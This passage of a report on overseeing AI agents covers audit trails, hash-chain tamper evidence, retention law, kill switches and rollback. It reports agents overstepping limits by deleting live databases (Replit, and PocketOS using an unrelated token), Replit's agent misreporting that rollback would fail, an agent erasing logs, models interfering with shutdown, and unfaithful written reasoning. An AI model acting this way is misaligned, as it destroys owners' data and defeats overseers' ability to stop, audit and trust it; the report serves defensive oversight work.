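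Even a full list of tool calls can omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of inputs and outputs do not capture. An approver's name, for example, does not show that the person looked at the request. The sample record therefore includes what Tan viewed and for how long. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. A reviewer who approves 500 refunds in a row at two seconds each is probably not checking them.

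### How the trail grows with class

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) expanded its logging as it gave more people access to coding agents. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, it began in October 2025 with its own employees and non-critical systems. During this phase it started building central logging and monitoring, which it wanted in place before developers in other agencies joined. Asking colleagues what happened can work within one team but becomes impractical across a whole government.

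| Class | What the trail contains | Who holds and protects it | How long to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A local history of tool calls and changes | The owner; the agent cannot edit it | 30 days |
| 2 | As Class 1, plus who made each request | The group, in a shared store | 90 days |
| 3 | As Class 2, plus versions, permissions, approvals and handoffs between agents | A central team that does not run the agent | 1 year |
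| 4 | As Class 3, plus the evidence behind each decision about a person | As Class 3, with a tamper-evident log that an outside party can check | 1 year, or longer if the law or an open complaint requires it |
| 5 | As Class 4, plus the state of the equipment before and after each command | An independent body holds a full, tamper-evident copy | At least as long as Class 4, with the period set by law or the supervising body |

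Neither the agencies nor IMDA divides logging into classes, so these steps and periods are judgements. For Class 1, the supplier should turn the history on by default, because few people will turn it on themselves before something goes wrong.

Agents in every class should be unable to change their own audit trails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Either measure would have stopped the patching agent in their example from erasing the firewall logs. The agent's program can send events to a separate logging service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be edited.

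### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Those controls restrict the agent, but an administrator may still be able to edit the log, and may want to if the log shows the administrator's own mistake. Tamper evidence makes such an edit visible. A common method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of its own record joined to the previous entry's hash:

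*h*ᵢ = *H*(recordᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Every hash therefore depends on all the records before it.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each record is just the amount of a payment. Its hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the amount and 3 times the previous hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose the agent makes payments of $200, $450 and $80, and someone later changes the second to $150.

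| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Correct hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 | 400 | $200 | 400 |
| 2 | $450 | 350 | $150 | 250 |
| 3 | $80 | 610 | $80 | 310 |

The forger has to do more and more work to hide the change:

1. If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates entry 2 gets 250, but the log still contains 350.
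2. If the forger also replaces 350 with 250, entry 2 looks right. Entry 3 now fails, because its hash should be 310 and the log contains 610.
3. If the forger replaces 610 with 310 as well, the whole chain is consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone.

An auditor who received the latest hash, 610, before the change can still detect the change, because the forged chain ends in 310. The latest hash must therefore be stored where the agent's operator cannot rewrite it, such as with an auditor or a regulator. The stored hash also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. If the third entry is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain, but it ends in 350 instead of 610.

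The toy function is too weak for real use. A second payment of $1,450 would also give 350, so a forger could substitute it without changing any hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records that give the same result.

If the operator sends the auditor the latest hash once an hour, it can rewrite up to an hour of entries before sending the next hash. For large payments, the operator can send the hash after every entry, which adds little traffic because a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes.

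A hash chain can reveal that a record changed, but it cannot restore the original, so a Class 5 system needs a full copy elsewhere. The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an action that nobody recorded. To find those, an auditor has to compare the trail with independent records, such as the bank's list of payments.

### How long the law requires records

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article specifies the logs' exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.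 Providers of other high-risk agents have to work out which events are relevant.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a company whose agent runs on a supplier's platform should secure access to the logs in its contract. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law requires. Under Article 21 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities can also demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

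Six months can be too short a time to keep a Class 4 agent's audit trail. If citizens have a year to appeal against a benefits decision, the agency could delete the evidence before an appeal arrives. The requirement to keep the trail for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" is a good reason to keep it longer.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market when its deadline arrives falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

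*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and that the standards for logging were still drafts. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is also a good basis for deciding what to log.

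Financial rules can require much longer periods. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must preserve certain records, including the general ledger, for six years and keep them easily accessible for the first two (Forvis Mazars, *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records*, 2022). If an agent posts entries to the ledger, the firm should expect this period to apply to those entries. It has to check separately which period, if any, applies to the rest of the agent's audit trail.

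The rule also covers tampering. Under the SEC's *Amendments Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements Broker Dealers*, a firm can keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion. The *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* still treats the second option as part of the rule. An agent's operator has the same choice. Storage that nobody can overwrite is easier to trust, but it makes personal data harder to correct or erase.

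### Too much to store and read

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive. Suppose a benefits agent takes 200 steps per application, each step adds 4 kB of text, and the model receives all the text so far at every step. A log that saves each full input stores 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 80,400 kB, or about 80 MB per application. A log that saves only the new text stores 800 kB. An auditor can still rebuild every input from the smaller log, provided it also records any text the program removed. For 100,000 applications a year, saving only the new text takes 80 GB instead of 8 TB.

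Reading the logs is more expensive. At five minutes per application, reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours. IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may need to pause the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. People should also read a random sample of the logs, because alerts only catch the kinds of failure someone expected.

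### Tracing an action through several agents

When agents delegate work to each other, the agent that makes a payment may not be the one that caused it. Suppose a manager asks a lead agent to settle a complaint. The lead agent has one agent read the order and another pay the refund. If the order agent misreads $45 as $450, the paying agent's log shows only a valid request from a trusted agent.

The error can be traced if every entry records the number of the overall task and the number of the entry that led to it. An investigator can then start at the payment and follow these links back through the lead agent's request to the misread order. The links are more reliable than timestamps, because the clocks on different computers may not match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a similar chain from source data to action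 and effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

The trail should also show how permission passed along the chain. The manager might allow the lead agent to refund up to $500 that day, and the lead agent might allow the paying agent one refund of $450 in the next ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording such chains of permissions, giving each permission an expiry time, and keeping one log of all exchanges between agents.

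Even a complete trail may not identify a single culprit. The order agent misread the amount, but the lead agent could have compared it with the complaint, and the designers could have required a second check. The agencies therefore recommend investigating the whole system as well as its parts. The trail also ends where another organisation's agent takes over, unless a contract gives the investigator access to that organisation's records.

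### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain a benefits decision may contain the applicant's income, illnesses and family circumstances. This gives attackers a second place to look for that data. The logging program should leave out passwords and keys, store sensitive details separately, and record who reads them.

Longer retention can also conflict with privacy law. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but deleting a name from a hash chain breaks the chain.

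One solution is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key, store the encrypted text outside the chain, and put only its hash in the chain. To erase the details, the operator destroys every copy of the key. The text becomes unreadable, but the chain still passes its checks. The operator should find out beforehand whether the regulator accepts this as erasure. Hashing an unencrypted identity number is not enough, because if there are only ten million possible numbers, a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match.

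### Stated reasons and real causes

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can easily mistake it for the cause of an action. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in exam questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator cannot assume that the written reasoning is complete.

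Recorded reasoning is still a useful source of hypotheses, as it was in the Singapore trial with the social assistance agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

An investigator can also test a stated reason by experiment. Suppose an agent refuses a refund and gives the reason that the order is more than 30 days old. The investigator runs the case 20 times unchanged and 20 times with a recent order date. If the refusals fall from 19 to 1, the date mattered. If they fall only from 19 to 18, something else probably caused the refusal. The test requires the same model, instructions and tools, so it may become impossible once the provider withdraws the model. An agency that has to explain a decision to a citizen should therefore check the facts and rules itself instead of copying the agent's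 reasoning.

### Whether organisations can produce their logs

A company may have a policy on keeping logs and still be unable to find them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. IAPP bases this on practice and gives no count of the companies affected.

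An organisation can measure its coverage by comparing the trail with records the agent does not control. If the payment service lists 1,000 refunds from the agent's account and the trail contains 988, coverage is 98.8%, and someone has to explain the other 12. The organisation can also compare its register of agents with the agents that sent log entries in the past week, to find any that are running unrecorded. To test retrieval, it can pick a payment from several months ago and ask someone outside the team to reconstruct it from the trail. The exercise should have a time limit, because the organisation may have only days to report a real incident.

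## Kill switches

A kill switch is a mechanism outside an agent that stops it and removes its power to act. People need one to stop an agent that is still doing harm, since an audit trail only helps them understand the failure afterwards. The switch has to be outside the agent because a faulty agent may not follow an instruction to stop, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

### The steps of a stop

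Suppose a shop's refund agent starts paying the wrong customers at two in the morning. A complete stop has seven steps:

1. Detect the fault. A monitoring program notices that refunds have reached ten times their usual rate and alerts the on-call engineer.
2. Decide what to stop. The engineer looks for an innocent explanation, such as a product recall. If nobody answers the alert, the program should pause the agent by itself. IMDA gives similar advice about approvals, which is to deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable.
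3. Trigger the stop. The engineer or the program sends the command to a control service that the agent cannot change.
4. Revoke the credentials. The payment service stops accepting requests from the agent.
5. Halt work in progress. The program around the model ends its loop, cancels waiting tool calls and stops any scripts the agent started.
6. Hand over unfinished tasks. A person or another agent receives a list of the customers who are still waiting and what the agent has already done for each.
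7. Confirm that nothing still runs. The engineer looks for leftover processes, scheduled jobs and other agents that the refund agent started.

Revoking the credentials comes before halting the program because revocation works even if the program does not respond. It also disables any copies that use the same credentials.

The last step needs evidence from outside the agent's own software, because a "stopped" status may mean only that the command was sent. The payment service's records are better evidence. New refunds there mean the stop failed, while rejected requests mean the credentials no longer work but something is still running.

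### One task, one agent or a whole fleet

A stop can be narrow or wide:

| Stop | What happens | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause one task | The agent keeps its place in that task and continues with the others | One customer's refund looks odd |
| Stop one agent | All its tasks end and its credentials stop working | The agent is paying many wrong customers |
| Stop a fleet | Every agent that shares a model, tool or supplier loses its access | The shared model has changed for the worse, or an attacker has stolen a shared key |

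An operator can stop a single task or agent only if the system can trace each action to its task and agent. The simplest way to stop the whole fleet is to route every tool call through one gateway that an operator can close. The register of agents lists what there is to stop.

When the cause is unknown, it is usually safer to start with the wider stop and release healthy agents one at a time, because the damage continues while people investigate. The exception is a fleet that supports an essential service, where a wide stop can do more harm than the fault.

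### How fast a stop has to be

The damage from a repeating fault is roughly

damage = *r* × *c* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

where *r* is the number of harmful actions per second, *c* is the cost of each, and the three times are the seconds spent detecting the fault, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. An agent that makes 5 wrong payments a second at $20 each loses $100 a second, or $60,000 in ten minutes. If detection took seven of those minutes and the stop itself took ten seconds, halving the detection time would save $21,000, while halving the stop time would save $500.

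A team can also use the formula to find the longest time it can allow. If it can tolerate a loss of *L*, the three times together must not exceed *L* / (*r* × *c*). The figures below are invented examples:

| Class | Fault | Harmful actions per second | Cost of each | Tolerable loss | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A notes assistant misfiles notes | 0.1 | $0.10 | $50 | 83 minutes |
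| 2 | A drafting agent overwrites the team's documents | 0.1 | $5 | $1,000 | 33 minutes |
| 3 | An IT agent locks employees out of their accounts | 0.5 | $20 | $3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | A refund agent pays the wrong customers | 5 | $20 | $6,000 | 1 minute |
| 5 | A grid agent cuts off a district | 0.1 | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 second |

At Class 4, an operator's pause command should take effect within 10 seconds, which leaves 50 seconds to detect the problem and decide to pause. If an alert takes five seconds and the engineer needs five minutes to reach a computer, the shop loses $31,500. The program therefore has to pause the agent automatically and let the engineer decide whether to resume it.

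Slowing the agent down may be cheaper than stopping it faster. A shop with 100,000 refund requests a year receives one about every five minutes. If it limits the agent to one refund every two seconds, customers will rarely notice, but the time allowed to stop the agent rises from one minute to ten.

No kill switch is fast enough for the Class 5 example. The agent sends a command every ten seconds, and the first bad one already causes ten times the tolerable loss. Only a check before the action, such as an interlock, can prevent that. The same is true of a leak, since an agent can send out a whole customer database in one action.

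People often hesitate to use a kill switch because they might be stopping a healthy service. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to find out whether an alert about a refund agent is real. Pausing the agent for that long costs $2,000 in extra work, and letting it run costs $60,000 if the fault is real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is more than 1 in 30.

### Knight Capital

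On August 1, 2012, a software fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital led to a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was a conventional program that sent orders to stock exchanges, but attempts to stop it went wrong in ways that could also happen with an agent. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

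In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that switched it on. The function had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The function now processed 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them, making 4 million trades.

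That is about 1,500 trades a second at an average loss of $115 each, or roughly $10 million a minute. Knight lost time at every stage:

- **Detection.** From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The market did not open until 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- **Decision.** When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting that software and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.
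- **Stopping.** Engineers looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

If the engineers had disconnected the servers first, their mistaken fix would not have sent more orders to the market. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group but had not put one on its order router. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, much less than its trading loss.

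### Rules for automated trading

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the American rule that Knight broke, concentrates on checks before an order reaches the market. A broker's controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. According to the SEC's guidance, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, and review its trading at least once a year. The rule does not mention a kill switch by name, but the SEC counted Knight's lack of guidance for responding to incidents as part of the violation.

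The EU requires a kill switch explicitly. The main duties in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) have close equivalents for agents:

| Duty of a trading firm | Equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel waiting actions for one task, one agent or a fleet |
| Know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order | Label each action with its task, agent and user |
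| Produce alerts within five seconds | Set a maximum detection time |
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated person turns it back on | Pause the agent after a set number of similar payments |
| Test systems and controls at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Test the switch while the agent is unusually busy |
| Shut down without disrupting the market | Stop at a point that leaves other systems in order |

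Testing under load is important because a fault often creates the load. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind on August 1 and gave inaccurate reports.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a trading firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

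ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block is a warning that a trader can override, but traders cannot override a hard block on their own. ESMA also expects firms that split a customer's order into smaller ones to check the total of the smaller orders against the original. This check would have caught Knight's fault, in which each small order could look normal while the total kept growing. An agent needs the same kind of check when it splits one approved payment into several.

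The EU's kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would not have reversed any of Knight's 4 million trades. Similarly, a kill switch for an agent does not undo actions the agent has already completed.

### The EU AI Act's stop duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, deployers must also suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these do not apply yet.

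Bringing an agent to a "safe state" can take more than a stop button. If someone stops a hospital's medication agent halfway through updating a patient's prescriptions, the patient may not be safe. Article 14 sets no time limit, so a provider has to work one out from the harm the system could do. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European standard for human oversight is still a draft, like the one for logging. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, may produce agents that evade oversight.

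According to ESMA, the Act does not currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk. A trading agent therefore falls under the older trading rules, which are much more specific about stopping a system.

### Whether a personal tool needs a kill switch

In ARC, kill switches first appear among the controls for the middle tier. Liu and colleagues offer each tier's controls only as examples, so ARC does not advise against a kill switch for low-risk agents. A developer could easily think it does, though.

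Even a single-owner tool is better with a simple way to stop it. A personal agent may work in the background while its owner sleeps, and it can affect strangers, as the gym-booking agent did. For an agent that only reads files while its owner watches, closing the program is enough. An agent that runs unattended needs a pause command the owner can send by phone and its own account, which the owner can disable. The supplier can build both once for all its users, so the cost per owner is small. The owner does not need an on-call engineer or a substitute agent.

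IMDA's advice on using OpenClaw is similar. It recommends separate credentials for the agent and warns against leaving it unsupervised for long periods.

### Stop, handoff and quarantine in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's draft specification allows six reasons for stopping an agent: a change in its behaviour, repeated violations of its rate limit, an attempt to exceed its privileges, an operator's command, a quarantine that lasts too long, and a session that lasts too long.

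Before stopping an agent, the software should try to hand the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute. If the handoff fails, the software marks the steps for compensation (undoing or offsetting them). It then calls a function that ends the agent, with a default time limit of five seconds. If nobody has registered such a function, or if it fails or exceeds the limit, the software records that the agent did not terminate.

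Recording failed stops is useful because it shows operators that the agent may still be running. But the software then removes the agent from the kill switch's register whether or not the attempt succeeded, which is riskier. If the first attempt fails, a second may have no function to call, and the operator will need another way to stop the agent, such as revoking its credentials.

Because the handoff happens before the credentials are revoked, the agent can continue to act during it, and the five-second limit does not cover that stage. If the agent is losing $100 a second, a 30-second handoff costs $3,000. A substitute may also make the same wrong payments, since it receives the steps the faulty agent chose. Revoking the credentials first and having someone review the steps before the handoff avoids both problems, though customers wait longer.

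Quarantine is a milder measure that isolates an agent temporarily, for five minutes by default, but Microsoft notes that its reference code records the quarantine without enforcing it. A team that uses this code unchanged could see an agent listed as quarantined while it keeps working.

### How stops fail

Stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave a customer missing money, for example if the agent has taken it from one account but not yet paid it into another. The conventional software that brings the system to a safe state needs its own credentials, because the agent's credentials no longer work, and a time limit, so that the clean-up does not delay the stop indefinitely. Payments that have already gone through have to be corrected separately.

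Some copies of an agent may be outside the operator's reach. The agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job for the next morning or run on an employee's own laptop. Access tokens, which are temporary credentials, can also let an agent keep acting after a stop if a service accepts them until they expire without checking whether they have been revoked. The refund agent could lose another $360,000 after the stop with a one-hour token, or $30,000 with a five-minute token.

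If a supplier runs the agent, the operator may depend on the supplier to stop it. ESMA therefore advises trading firms to make sure they can suspend or terminate outsourced trading without the supplier's consent. It also helps if the service that receives the agent's requests can block the agent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill switch and to use it when a member cannot delete its orders and asks for help. A company can similarly arrange for its bank to block an agent's payments.

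People may also be afraid to use a working kill switch if the organisation cannot manage without the agent. IMDA warns that employees can forget how to do critical work by hand once agents have taken it over. Their hesitation adds to the decision time in the damage formula, so from Class 3 upwards the team needs a fallback that it has already rehearsed.

People can misuse the switch as well. An attacker who gains control of it can shut down a public service, and one who can trigger false alerts may not need access to the switch. The operator should restrict fleet stops to a few people, record every use and require authorisation to restart. Pausing a single agent should stay easy, because a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than a late one.

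### Rehearsing the stop

A kill switch that nobody has tested may fail because a function is missing, a password has expired or only the author understands the instructions. A rehearsal should include all seven steps, with a harmless fault planted in a test copy of the agent. The team should measure the time from the first bad action to the last and compare it with the time allowed. It should record the times for detection, decision and stopping separately, since delays in each need a different remedy.

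| Class | How often | What to rehearse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | At set-up and after major updates | The owner pauses the agent and checks that it can no longer open a file |
| 2 | Once a year | A member who did not build the agent stops it |
| 3 | Every six months | Operators stop a busy test copy and hand over its tasks |
| 4 | Every three months, sometimes at night without warning | Staff stop the agent, involve its suppliers and run the fallback service |
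| 5 | Every month in a simulator and once a year on the live system | Operators take over by hand and then restore the agent |

These intervals are judgements. EU trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements once a year, but the models and tools behind an agent may change more often. Every class should also repeat the rehearsal after a change to the switch, as ESMA recommends for trading firms.

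Rehearsals reveal slow decisions and missing instructions, but they are too few to show that a switch is reliable. By the method used for sample sizes, four successful rehearsals rule out only failure rates above 53%. A team can add a daily automatic test that starts a dummy agent, stops it and checks that its credentials no longer work. After 299 days without a failure, the team can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 for the part of the stop that the test covers, if conditions have stayed the same.

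A rehearsal can itself cause an incident. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend and mistakenly left the test data in use. When trading began on Monday, one of its systems quoted prices based on that data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Each rehearsal should end with a check that the team has removed the test data, restored the credentials and turned the alerts back on.

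## Rollback and repair of an agent's actions

A kill switch stops an agent from doing more damage, but people still have to repair the damage it has already done. Rollback returns an agent, or the data it changed, to an earlier known state. When an action can't be undone, a compensating action, such as a refund after a wrong charge, offsets it.

### The agent, its data and the outside world

Suppose a shop rewords its refund agent's instructions, and the agent then pays 400 refunds to customers who are not entitled to them. The shop has three things to restore:

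| What to restore | What is wrong | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent (model version, instructions, tools and memory) | The new instructions are faulty | Go back to the previous version |
| The data it changed | 400 orders are marked as refunded | Correct the records |
| Its effects on the world | 400 customers have the money and an email about it | Ask for the money back or accept the loss |

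Restoring the old instructions prevents more wrong refunds. It doesn't change the order records, which are in a separate database, or recover money already refunded.

A partial rollback can also cause new errors. If the shop restores the order records without recovering the money, the 400 customers can claim a second refund. If it restores the agent's memory from the day before, the agent has no record of the valid refunds it has paid since then and may pay them again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent retries after a restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's working context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. Neither system can recover money from a customer's bank account, so the shop should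 exclude the audit trail from any rollback and check the restored agent and data against it before the agent restarts.

### Snapshots and staged writes

Restoring a snapshot, a copy of data at one moment, is simple, but it also removes any changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent and then a colleague had edited. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had added later.

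Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. The gym-booking agent did not meet the second condition because it could remove a stranger from a waiting list but not put them back.

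Staged writes avoid much of this trouble. The agent makes its changes in a copy or a queue, and the system applies them to the live data only after a person or program checks the differences. Until then, undoing the changes just means discarding them. Staging adds a delay, during which the live data may change, so the system has to check for conflicts again before it applies anything.

### Sagas and compensating actions

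A database can group changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. An airline and a hotel do not share a database, so an agent that books with both needs another method. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents.

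Suppose an agent arranges a conference trip in four steps, and the fourth fails:

| Step | Result | Compensating action | Money lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Book a flight for $600 | Booked | Cancel within the free 24-hour period | $0 |
| 2. Book a hotel for $450 | Booked | Cancel before the hotel's deadline | $0 |
| 3. Buy a conference ticket for $300 | Bought, with no refunds | Give up the place | $300 |
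| 4. Rent a car | Failed, because no cars are left | None needed | $0 |

As each step finishes, the program around the agent logs it with the details needed to cancel it, such as the booking number. When the car rental fails, the program tries again, then looks for an alternative, such as a taxi. If nothing works, it goes backwards through the log, cancelling the ticket, then the hotel, then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the hotel gives free cancellation only to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could cost the company $450.

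The company cannot fully offset the third step, because the organiser keeps the $300. If the agent had bought the ticket last, the car rental would have failed before the agent spent the money. An agent should generally wait until the other steps have succeeded before taking the one that is hardest to undo.

Compensating actions can also fail. In Perera and colleagues' pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first failure and reports the error. If the ticket cancellation failed, the hotel and flight would stay booked until someone intervened, perhaps after the free cancellation periods had ended. If their program cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous for a payment tool, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may need more work. Waghmare and Sufi's software more safely treats unrecognised actions as irreversible.

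Microsoft's draft specification also calls for offsetting completed steps in reverse order after a failed step has used up its retries (two by default). Each action can declare an undo function and a period during which that function works. This period is zero by default and cannot exceed 24 hours, so it cannot represent a hotel's seven-day cancellation period.

### What experiments on undo have found

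Research on undoing agents' actions is still thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers.

Perera and colleagues compared their log-based recovery with methods in which a language model plans the recovery. On complex problems, theirs was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and the amount of text the model had to process. This is a good reason to have ordinary code undo an agent's actions, though faster recovery may not be more complete.

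*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover when a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 and sees only a timeout. If it retries, the customer may pay twice. The researchers ran each task with and without such a fault to separate agents that recover badly from agents that could not do the task at all.

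Agents using two small open models completed 84% of tasks when no fault occurred. When a fault occurred in tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered 47% of the time. Agents using two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of tasks when no fault occurred, but recovered from faults just 21% of the time when they only retried. Those retries duplicated an action in 58% of trials.

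The best remedy was to change the services rather than the model, by making them all recognise idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and not charge again. In the standard test, only three of the twelve tasks used services that recognised such keys, and recovery with the commercial models rose to just 33%. When the researchers added key support to every service, recovery reached 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Compensating actions such as refunds need the same protection, because repeating them also sends money in error.

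On four tasks where a fault interrupted a change halfway, agents that retried never recovered, with or without keys. Checking the system's state before retrying raised recovery to 26%, but all of those successes came from one task. The services were simulated and there were few tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over. Sah and colleagues also left sagas and snapshots out of the comparison.

### Databases that agents deleted

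In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he reported in posts from July 18, reprinted by LatestLY (2025), that it did and that he got the data back. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, a safeguard it began to introduce after the incident. The owner of a deleted database should try the recovery tools or ask the provider before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone.

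The best-documented case of 2026 is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. On April 24, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. It decided to delete a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data.

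Several safeguards were missing. The token gave access to the whole account. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the company had not made the choice obvious. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but erased those deleted through its API immediately. The customer's backups were in the same volume as the data, so they were lost too.

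PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its newer customers were then missing from the database, though the payment provider was still billing them. Railway also had off-site disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that API deletions now also wait 48 hours before becoming permanent. That may still be too short, since a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before most offices open.

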